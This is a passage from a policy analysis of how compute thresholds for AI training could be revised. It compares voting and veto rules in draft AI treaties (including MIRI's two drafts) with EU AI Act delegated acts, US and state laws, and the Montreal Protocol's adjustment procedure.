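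ControlAI, a group Miotti is affiliated with, would turn the institutes into independent national regulators with the power to license developers. Each institute's threshold would then be legally binding in its own country, even if another institute chose a different number.

Membership is another difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. They list institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but China had no official national institute when they wrote, and five Chinese institutions shared the equivalent work. The parties would have to agree on who would represent China and how states with no institute would take part. A government can also change its institute's purpose. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and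 gave it a mission more focused on American competitiveness.

The institutes would also have unequal access to evidence. Some tests require access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that the institutes will need to recognise each other's results. An institute in a country with no frontier developer would have to vote on a new threshold using evidence it could not check.

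Suppose three institutes have to revise a threshold of 10^24 FLOP after one year. One assumes g is 1.57 and proposes 6.4 × 10^23, the second assumes 3 and proposes 3.3 × 10^23, and the third assumes 6 and proposes 1.7 × 10^23. If the decision must be unanimous and they can't agree, the threshold stays at 10^24, although all three wanted to lower it. If the strictest proposal wins, the threshold falls to 1.7 × 10^23. If the middle proposal wins, it falls to 3.3 × 10^23, and no institute can move that result towards its own preference by exaggerating its estimate.

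The treaty therefore needs a decision rule even if it lets experts set the threshold. Under Article III of MIRI's draft, if the executive council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Neither Miotti's draft nor the Conditional AI Safety Treaty has an equivalent rule, as the table shows.

| | Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous AI | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
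|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 10^24 FLOP for the ban, 10^21 for regulation | None; the institutes choose it |
| Where the number sits | Article II, in the main text | Outside the treaty text |
| Who may change it | Unclear: the parties review it, and a future agency would adjust it | The AI safety institutes |
| Voting rule | None | None |
| When a change binds | No rule; under the Vienna Convention, only once a state accepts it | No rule |
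| What applies without agreement | No rule; presumably the old number | No rule |

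## MIRI's two draft agreements: majority vote and two-state veto

MIRI's technical governance team has worked out revision rules in more detail than Miotti or Scholefield and colleagues, in two draft agreements. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues against building superintelligence. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed in November. Both start from the same compute thresholds, but the September draft lets a majority of a 15-member council change them, while the November draft lets either the United States or China block any change.

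### The numbers and where they sit

Both drafts set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, the start of monitoring at 10^22 and the limit on post-training (training after the main run) at 10^23. They count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so states could not stop people from using them but could prevent large modifications.

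MIRI describes its choice of thresholds as a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that exist when the agreement begins, or with 10^22 FLOP and methods developed illegally afterwards. Evidence against the first assumption would be a reason to lower the ban threshold, and evidence against the second would be a reason to lower the monitoring threshold.

The September draft puts the numbers in Article IV, one of the treaty's main articles. MIRI included them there only to make the draft more concrete, and acknowledges in the introduction that such details "plausibly wouldn't be included in the treaty itself". It gives the example of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

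Article IV repeats the 10^24 FLOP figure in the ban, in the duty to report smaller runs, and in the rule on exemptions, which creates a small drafting problem. If the agency lowered the ban to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and left the other mentions alone, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be illegal under one paragraph and eligible for approval under the next. The November draft avoids this by defining each threshold once, in Article II, and referring to it by name everywhere else. Defining the thresholds once in an annex could also prevent the inconsistency.

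Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The analogy supports writing a number into a treaty but is little help with revising that number, because the capability achievable with 10^24 FLOP increases each year while the destructive power of a kiloton stays the same.

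### A majority of fifteen

The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat led by a Director-General. Under Article III, the conference meets at least once a year and can revise annexes, but only on the council's recommendation. The conference has no role in changing the compute thresholds, because they are not in an annex. The secretariat proposes a new threshold, and the council accepts or rejects it.

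The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats on the executive council. The conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread across regions. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. If all 15 vote, eight can change a threshold, even if all five permanent members oppose the change.

A minority of six could still block a change by staying away, because the council needs ten members for a quorum. If every member attended, defeating the same change would take eight votes.

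Under these rules, moving the thresholds into an annex would make them harder to change. The council would still have to recommend each new number, and the conference would then have to adopt it, perhaps months later. The draft does not state what majority the conference would need. Drafters who want the numbers in an annex would do better to give that annex its own procedure and make the council's vote final.

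Article IV requires two thirds of the council to agree before the agency can exempt an activity such as medical technology from the limits, but raising the threshold for everyone takes only a simple majority. Eight states that lacked the votes to exempt one project could therefore raise the limit for all projects. MIRI presumably did not intend this, and a later draft could require two thirds for any increase.

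### Two vetoes

The November draft replaces the agency with a looser coalition. Its executive council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country can block a change. A Coalition Technical Body takes over the secretariat's work, and each council member can veto the body's decisions. The council can invite other parties to join its debates, but they have no vote.

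The two-state draft is unclear about whether a new threshold needs both members' approval or only the absence of a veto. Some provisions allow the technical body to modify thresholds subject to a veto, which would resemble tacit acceptance. Others describe the technical body as proposing changes and require consensus for all "proactive" council decisions. The difference matters when one government is undecided, because its silence could either let the change through or block it. The draft sets no deadline for a veto. Under both readings, an open objection from either state would stop the change.

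Scher and colleagues argue that an AI agreement is viable only with the United States and China, so its rules should reflect their power and security interests. They also argue that an agreement can respond fastest when few parties must approve a change. A further advantage, in their view, is that short-term pressure can't relax the thresholds unless both states give in to it.

The argument from power is the strongest of these. A vote of 14 to 1 could formally bind the United States or China, but the other states would gain little from a lower limit that one of the two leading AI powers ignored. The argument from speed is weaker, because two governments can agree faster than 15 only when they want the same thing. If they disagree, they can't act at all, while a majority council still can. The November draft also allows the council to expand, and each new member would have a veto.

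The veto can block a necessary cut to the thresholds as well as a hasty increase. This matters most if the draft's restrictions on research fail, because the parties would then have to lower the thresholds quickly.

The two council members can amend even the main articles by consensus, and no other party has to accept the amendment before it takes effect. A state that objects can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Treaties that bind states to later changes are often defended on the grounds that states are free to leave, but that defence is much less convincing when leaving carries this condition.

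Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a shorter version of their paper in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. It keeps the thresholds, the two-member council and the argument for having few decision-makers, but refers readers to the full paper for the agreement's articles, so the revision rules are still those of November 2025.

### The thirty-day emergency power

Both drafts allow the Director-General to change a compute threshold immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The Director-General can use the same power to change how large a chip cluster must be for inspectors to monitor it and which research is restricted. Neither draft defines a security risk or limits how large the change can be.

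The power to change the thresholds is a lot for one official to hold. Both drafts presume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The November draft permits states to respond to such attempts with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Lowering a threshold therefore increases the number of training runs that could provoke an attack.

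Suppose the Director-General cuts the ban threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and one council member objects. That member could be any of the 15 under the September draft, but must be the United States or China under the November draft.

| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The cut takes effect | The cut takes effect |
| Day 1 | After 24 hours without consensus, the council votes 14 to 1 for the cut | The two members disagree, and the cut continues unless an early veto ends it |
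| Day 31 | The threshold is 3 × 10^23 FLOP | The threshold is 10^24 FLOP again |

The November draft keeps emergency changes in effect for thirty days, but it also gives each member a general veto over the technical body, so a member might be able to veto a change sooner. The thirty-day rule would probably prevail because it is more specific, though an objecting state could plausibly argue otherwise.

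Even a full thirty days would not delay a developer for long. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about 12 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a developer with that many chips could wait for the cut to lapse and then finish a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP in about six days. The main benefit of the thirty days is time for the two governments to examine the evidence and negotiate.

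The November draft gives the state that wants to lower the threshold another way to limit training. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may withhold it. If China vetoed the cut, American inspectors could still impose the stricter limit in practice by refusing to approve any run above 3 × 10^23 FLOP. China might retaliate by refusing other runs. Still, a veto would do much more to protect the official threshold than to protect a developer's ability to train up to it. Under the September draft, by contrast, a run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

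Neither draft expressly prevents the Director-General from reissuing a cut after it lapses. An opponent could argue that a reissued cut is the old one continuing without approval, which both drafts rule out. The Director-General could then set the limit at 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP instead and call that a new change. About twelve such changes a year would keep a lower limit in force indefinitely.

The council could respond by recalling the Director-General, but the September draft requires two thirds of the votes for a recall. A majority of eight or nine could reject the cut every month but be unable to remove the official who kept reissuing it. Under the November draft, a recall presumably needs consensus, so the state that favoured the cut could protect the Director-General until the four-year term ended. A treaty could prevent this by requiring the council's approval for any emergency change that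 resembles one that recently lapsed.

### Unanimity and silence in Article XIV

The September draft has separate rules for amending its main text. Under *Article XIV*, a third of the parties must support an amendment before formal consideration can begin, and every party must then accept it. But under the next paragraph, a proposal that the executive council recommends counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

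A single objection blocks an amendment under either rule, but silence blocks it only when every party must accept it. If 97 of a treaty's 100 parties accept an amendment and three never reply, the amendment fails under that rule. Where silence counts as approval, it passes after 90 days if the council has recommended it.

The 90-day rule resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes, except that the September draft has no next step after an objection. Read literally, the draft would let states amend a main article by staying silent for three months, which is less time than many parliaments would need to debate the amendment. MIRI may have meant the rule for technical changes only. Scher and colleagues, discussing the November draft, note that the convention distinguishes amendments from technical changes and suggest that similar language could be added.

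The distinction matters for a compute threshold because Article XIV defines an amendment as a revision to the main body and articles of the treaty, and the threshold is in an article. A state that opposed lowering the threshold could therefore argue that the change needed unanimous acceptance. Article IV should defeat that argument, since it expressly allows the secretariat to modify the threshold, but the argument would be harder to make at all if the threshold were in an annex.

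Both drafts also provide for a review conference every three years. If g were 3, the appropriate ban threshold would fall 27-fold between conferences, so these meetings could not keep the agreed threshold up to date. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter.

### Evidence for a revision

Article XIII of the September draft lets the agency test models that developers have declared and trained within the limits. The results are meant to help the council decide whether to revise the thresholds. The November draft gives its technical body the same power. Scher and colleagues want the tests to show what capabilities different amounts of training compute produce, and whether new prompting methods have made old models more capable.

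Suppose a new model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP scores as well as one that took 10^24 FLOP when the agreement began. The technical body would then have evidence that training had become about three times more efficient. This evidence would come from the compute levels the treaty regulates, which are far above those in the recent experiments on algorithmic progress.

However, the tests would miss some kinds of progress. Under the November draft, monitored runs can use only approved techniques, so their results would reveal little about methods developed in secret. Developers do not have to declare runs below 10^22 FLOP. Neither draft specifies a test result that would oblige the Director-General to propose a cut, so council members could disagree about whether the same results justified one.

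Council members would also have unequal access to the results. The November draft requires the technical body to share all its information with the United States and China. The September draft allows the agency to give parties only a summary, and the Director-General decides whether to release more. Under that draft, the 15 council members might have to vote after 24 hours on evidence that most of them hadn't seen in full.

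### The 16-chip limit

A ban on large training runs is useful only if inspectors can detect violations, so MIRI chose its thresholds together with a limit on unmonitored chips. Both drafts require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it.

Scher and colleagues assume that each chip runs at half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second and need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore cross that threshold fairly easily.

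Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They still accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

Because the FLOP threshold and the cluster limit are linked, the parties could not safely revise the threshold alone. If they cut it to 3 × 10^23, 16 unmonitored chips could reach it in about seven months. To restore the two-year margin, they would also have to lower the cluster limit to about five chips. They might also have to change how they measure a cluster. MIRI's September draft limits only computing speed, while the November draft adds a limit on memory to make it harder to spread an illegal run across many small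 clusters.

The Director-General's emergency power also covers the cluster limit, but thirty days is too short for such a change. The November draft gives states 120 days to move large clusters into declared facilities when the agreement enters into force, and Scher and colleagues' timetable allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. An emergency cut from 16 chips to five would probably lapse before most states had found the clusters it covered.

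## Compute thresholds in EU and US law

MIRI's councils are only a proposal, but lawmakers and officials in the EU and the US have already decided who may change a compute threshold. The EU gave that power to its executive, the European Commission, and allowed its two lawmaking institutions to object. President Biden's order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. California asks a state department for advice and leaves the decision to its legislature. By the summer of 2026, no revision under any of these arrangements had taken effect, and President Trump had revoked Biden's order.

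### A presumption that developers can contest

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the act calls "high-impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

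The threshold creates only a presumption, so a model's classification can depart from it in either direction. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can submit evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and access to tools, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

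These two exceptions reduce the harm from an outdated threshold. If 10^25 FLOP is too low, the developer of an unremarkable model can ask for an exemption, and if it is too high, the Commission can designate models that fall below it. But each case takes time and evidence, so the exceptions work best when few models need them.

A treaty could copy this for a reporting threshold. Copying it for a ban would be harder, because the developer would have to make its case before training the model. However, a treaty body could accept forecasts of benchmark results, as the Commission does.

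### Why the EU's number should probably rise

Unlike most of the draft treaties, the AI Act states the purpose of its threshold. The European Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve. The threshold is therefore meant to identify frontier models, and it should rise as the largest training runs grow.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same use. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and does not represent the Commission's position. It advises regulators to use compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms make it increasingly hard to track a particular level of capability. It also proposes regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

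By that standard, 10^25 FLOP is already too low. Nobody publishes an official count of the models above it, but Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by mid-2025. If 10^25 was the right number when the EU's institutions agreed on the act in December 2023, and the largest training runs have since grown by 4× a year, the equivalent at the end of 2026 would be about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. At 5× a year, it would be more than 10^27.

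Article 51 could still lead to disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold. It requires updates in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", and a state that wanted a stricter law could cite algorithmic improvements as a reason to lower the threshold. Under the act's definition, however, better algorithms justify a lower threshold only if some of the most advanced models take less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

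### How the Commission can change it

The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which changes limited parts of an EU law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, grant this power in the law itself.

After adopting a delegated act, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the change takes effect if neither objects within three months, though either can extend this period by another three. The change can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. Under the EU's founding treaties, an objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, which depends on both the number of states and their population.

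This resembles tacit acceptance, except that only two institutions, not individual states, can object. France could not block a new threshold alone, or even together with Germany. Under the November version of MIRI's agreement, by contrast, either the United States or China could block one by objecting.

The procedure is also fairly quick. If the largest training runs grow by 5× a year, a threshold that was correct on adoption would be too low by a factor of just over 2 after the full six months, and by a factor of 25 after two years of ratification. The Commission also needs time to draft the act and consult experts from the member states, so the real delay would be longer than six months.

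The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the period ends, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before each period ends. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time.

### Two years at 10^25

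The Commission has been slow to use this power. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP. Parliament and the Council had just amended other parts of the act through the Digital Omnibus package, but they did not change the threshold.

Governments had been asking for a change for at least a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for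 AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

The wording of Article 51 helps explain the delay. The Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary", but the article sets no date for a review and no test of necessity. The Commission also has some reason to delay, since companies want to know which rules will apply to a model they are planning. If a treaty gave a technical body the same power on the same terms, amendments might also be delayed, even if every step after the proposal were fast.

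The Commission moved much faster on a lower threshold, set in its guidelines rather than in the act, which indicates whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. It proposed 10^22 FLOP in April 2025 and had raised the number to 10^23 by July, because the models below that level in its list of examples were non-commercial research models. The change took less than three months and needed no approval from Parliament or the Council. But the guidelines do not bind developers, and a model's actual abilities can justify classifying it differently from what the threshold indicates.

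The guidelines also contain the rules for counting compute towards the 10^25 threshold, and changing those rules can have the same effect as changing the threshold. Developers that use distillation currently don't have to count the teacher model's training compute. A student model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25, is below the threshold today but would be far above it if the Commission decided to count the teacher's compute too. The EU's Court of Justice could reject that reading of the act, but Parliament and the Council would have no period in which to object. In a treaty, states that insisted on a vote over the threshold would probably want one over the counting rules too.

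Developers may use any method to estimate compute if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. At 5× annual growth, the largest runs grow by 30% in about two months. Revising a threshold more often than that is not worthwhile, because the revisions would correct for changes smaller than the permitted error.

### Biden's interim number

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, as the first working example of a compute threshold. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the models that developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

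This drafting is useful because the order had a numerical threshold from the first day, however slowly the department acted, and everyone knew that the threshold was provisional. A treaty could likewise start with an interim threshold that applies until the parties agree on another.

The secretary of commerce could change the threshold without a vote in Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept the threshold at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final and less than 15 months after the threshold was set. He could do this alone because the order rested on presidential authority and Congress had never voted on the number. A treaty threshold would be more durable in one respect, because it would still bind the other parties if one state withdrew.

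### Advice in California and a cost test in New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It also sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and developers who train models above it must follow safety and transparency rules. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must assess whether the definition of a frontier model still reflects the technology, the scientific literature and accepted standards. The department can only recommend a change, which the legislature must then enact.

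Scholefield and colleagues note that California's earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency revise the threshold. SB 53 kept that power with elected lawmakers.

California's procedure sets a date for recommending a new threshold, but adopting it can take another year. If the department recommended a new number in January 2027, the legislature might pass it that autumn, and an ordinary California law would then take effect in January 2028. The legislature could also ignore the recommendation and leave the threshold at 10^26.

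California may also want to move its threshold in the opposite direction from the EU, lowering it to cover models behind the frontier. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point to a finding in SB 53 that such models may also pose significant catastrophic risks and that further legislation may be needed.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027. The version that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe covers models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute to train, as well as models distilled from them. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, she announced amendments to bring it closer to California's law and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Such an office can recommend a new definition, but it can change a statutory definition only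 if the legislature gives it that power.

The cost test is relevant to treaty drafters because its coverage can change with compute prices, without a vote. On chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so it meets both tests. If compute becomes 1.5× cheaper in a year, the same run costs about $93 million and is no longer covered. From then on, the cost test determines which models the law covers, and developers can use more compute without being covered as prices fall.

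A threshold based on training cost suits a law aimed at the richest developers, but it would be dangerous in a ban. Cheaper chips would allow larger training runs under the same limit, while better algorithms made each run more productive. A treaty would also have to specify whose prices to use, since chip and electricity prices differ between countries.

### An export limit tied to the best open model

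In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights (learned parameters) of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule did not restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The department reasoned that restricting a model achieves little if foreign users can download a better one.

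Suppose a company has a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and needs a licence under American export law to send the weights abroad. If another developer then publishes the weights of a stronger model, the first company no longer needs a licence, even though officials have not changed the rule or its 10^26 FLOP threshold. The second developer might be in China or France and might not have considered the American rule.

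This exemption probably made little difference in early 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then among the largest open-weight models, had taken about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule's requirements, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

A moving reference point like this avoids the need to agree on g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. It still requires a way to compare models, and one model might be better at programming while another is better at biology. By contrast, the inflation indexes in some transport treaties use figures that governments already publish for other purposes.

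In a treaty that bans training, the reference point would also encourage violations. If the ban applied only to models stronger than the best open-weight model, a developer could break the ban, publish the resulting model and thereby raise the limit for everyone. The limit could never come back down, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. The reference point makes more sense for a treaty's export controls, where the availability of an equal model weakens the case for a restriction.

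### The missing legislature

Parliament and the Council could safely give the Commission a fast procedure because they can object to its decisions, revoke its power or rewrite Article 51. Congress could have overridden the Commerce Department, and California's legislature can ignore its advisers. A conference of the parties has no legislature above it. If it adopts a bad threshold, a state that disagrees can try to persuade the others, seek an amendment that each state must ratify, or leave the treaty.

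A treaty could follow the EU by having a technical body set each new threshold, which would take effect after three months unless the conference objected. If an objection required a majority in a treaty with 100 parties, 51 would have to object, so a new threshold opposed by 30 states, including the United States and China, would still legally bind all 100. If a single objection were enough, every state would have a veto.

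These EU rules can work even when some member states are outvoted, because the Commission enforces them itself. It can fine a developer up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover, and governments and companies can challenge its decisions in a court they all accept. A treaty body would usually depend on the outvoted state to enforce the new limit against its own companies. The drafters might therefore give extra weight to objections from states that host most of the world's AI chips, though other states would resent this.

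The time limit on the Commission's power would be easier to adopt. A parliament might be more willing to ratify a treaty that let a technical body revise the threshold for five years instead of indefinitely. The treaty would have to specify how many states could block a renewal, and whether the latest threshold would stay in force if the power lapsed.

Drafters could also combine the EU's procedure with California's fixed date. The Commission can change the EU's threshold but has no deadline for doing so, and California's department cannot change its threshold itself. Each year, the treaty's technical body would have to either propose a new threshold or publish its reasons for keeping the old one. Any proposal would take effect unless enough states objected.

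## The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

A treaty can also let its conference of the parties set new numbers that bind every party, including those that voted against them. The usual model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can adjust a limit or a deadline by a two-thirds vote, without ratification, and have done so at seven meetings since 1990.

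Most of the Protocol's limits cap each party's production and consumption of a chemical at a percentage of its own level in a past year, and the percentage falls over time, usually to zero. The best known of these chemicals are CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. An adjustment can change the percentages and dates for chemicals the treaty already covers, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each state must ratify.

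### From assessment to binding number

The procedure is in Article 2(9), which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reproduces in *Article 2*. Under Article 6, the parties assess the treaty's controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels, and they must base any adjustment on these assessments.

The secretariat must then send each proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The deadline for the meeting that opened in Vienna on 5 December 1995 was therefore early June. The notice period gives governments time to consult their industries and prevents a majority from introducing a new number at the meeting.

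At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus, which in practice means that nobody formally objects. They can vote only as a last resort. Only votes for and against count, and a proposal needs two thirds of them to pass, including a majority of those cast by developing countries and a majority of those cast by the other parties.

The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies the parties of the decision, which binds all of them six months after the notice. According to the notice for the Vienna adjustments, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (United Nations, 1995), the parties adopted them on 7 December 1995, the depositary sent the notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August. That was eight months after the decision and at least fourteen months after the proposal.

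Only part of this delay, the six months' notice before the meeting, is compulsory. Article 2(9) lets the parties choose a different starting date in the decision itself, and in Vienna they used this option to postpone one change, on the pesticide methyl bromide, until January 1997. They could presumably also choose an earlier date.

### "Three point one" becomes "two point eight"

One of the Vienna adjustments replaces the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in Article 2F. That article limits HCFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer less than CFCs and that industry adopted partly to replace them. From 1996, a developed country's HCFC limit was its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus a percentage of its CFC consumption that year. The adjustment lowered that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8.

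Suppose a country consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 4,000 tonnes of HCFCs in 1989, weighted by the damage each chemical does. Its limit would have fallen from 7,100 tonnes to 6,800, a cut of about 4%. No parliament had to approve the new limit as a treaty change, although governments still had to enforce it at home.

A compute annex could work the same way. The treaty would define the ban and refer to an annex for the compute threshold, and an adjustment would replace "10^24" with "3.3 × 10^23" in one place.

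The parties can also adjust the ozone-depleting potentials used to weight each substance. In Vienna they reduced methyl bromide's from 0.7 to 0.6. The equivalent for compute would be a rule for converting 16-bit operations into 32-bit ones, so the Protocol is a precedent for adjusting a limit and its counting rules through the same procedure. But a new counting rule would matter more for compute. The limit on methyl bromide is a percentage of past consumption, so a new weight changes the limit and the consumption counted against it in the same proportion, and the effects should largely cancel out. A compute threshold is an absolute number, so a rule that counted each operation as half as much would let developers use twice as many operations before reaching it.

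### Who could block a vote

The original voting rule protected the largest consumers of the chemicals. Under the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2*, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, and those supporters had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. Small consumers therefore could not impose a cut on the United States and the European Community, then the largest consumers, by outnumbering them.

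In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with the two separate majorities through the London Amendment (UNEP, *Annex II*, 1990). To see the effect, suppose 100 parties vote. Sixty are developing countries that together account for 15% of consumption. The other 40 account for 85%, and two of them together account for 55% of the total.

| Supporters of the proposal | 1987 rule | 1990 rule |
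|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the two largest consumers | Fails, with 45% of consumption | Passes |
| All 40 other parties and 27 developing countries | Passes | Fails, without a majority of developing countries |
| All 60 developing countries and 7 small consumers | Fails, with about 20% of consumption | Fails, without a majority of the other parties |

The new rule took the power to block from a few large consumers and gave developing countries a collective veto. The parties had a practical reason to offer this veto. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that the 60 parties then accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of the chemicals, but that 100 UN members had not joined. Two of these, evidently China and India, together had over a third of the world's population. Their consumption was low but likely to grow, and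 under the old rule they would have had little influence on the limits to that growth. One developing country told the meeting that it already had to turn away investors because of its CFC quota.

The voting rule is in the Protocol's main text, so changing it required ratification. The London Amendment entered into force only in August 1992, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) includes both versions of the rule because the old one still applied to parties that had not ratified the new one. If the parties had needed a vote at their November 1992 meeting, they could have argued about which majority was required. An AI treaty should therefore start with a voting rule that its parties can accept, whether it gives the extra protection to groups of states or, like the 1987 rule, to the states with the largest share of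 the regulated activity.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the seven meetings, held between 1990 and 2018. The table gives the main change at each. Its dates are for developed countries unless otherwise noted.

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1990 | CFCs: a full phase-out by 2000 replaces a 50% cut |
| 1992 | CFCs: phase-out moves from 2000 to 1996. Halons, used in fire extinguishers: from 2000 to 1994 |
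| 1995 | Methyl bromide: first phase-out date, 2010. HCFCs: lower limit |
| 1997 | Methyl bromide: phase-out moves from 2010 to 2005, with 2015 for developing countries |
| 1999 | CFCs made in developed countries for use in developing ones: production ends in 2010 |
| 2007 | HCFCs: phase-out in developing countries moves from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing equipment |
| 2018 | HCFCs: developed countries may use their small remaining allowance for a few more purposes |

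The first round of adjustments shows how quickly a number can go out of date. The 1987 treaty required a 20% cut in CFCs from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998. By June 1990, UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, was telling the parties that these targets would not save the ozone layer. The parties therefore replaced both cuts before either took effect.

The parties moved other deadlines even further in 1992. They brought forward the phase-out of the solvent methyl chloroform, which the London Amendment had set for 2005, by nine years. The consolidated treaty text in the Saint Lucia Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023) shows that they also brought forward the phase-out of carbon tetrachloride, another solvent, by four years.

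Adjustments took effect much faster than amendments. The parties adopted the London adjustments and the London Amendment at the same meeting. The adjustments took effect for every party on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect 17 months later, and by July 1993 only 65 parties had ratified it. The 1992 adjustments took ten months and the 2007 adjustments took about eight, according to the Canadian research institute IISD (2008).

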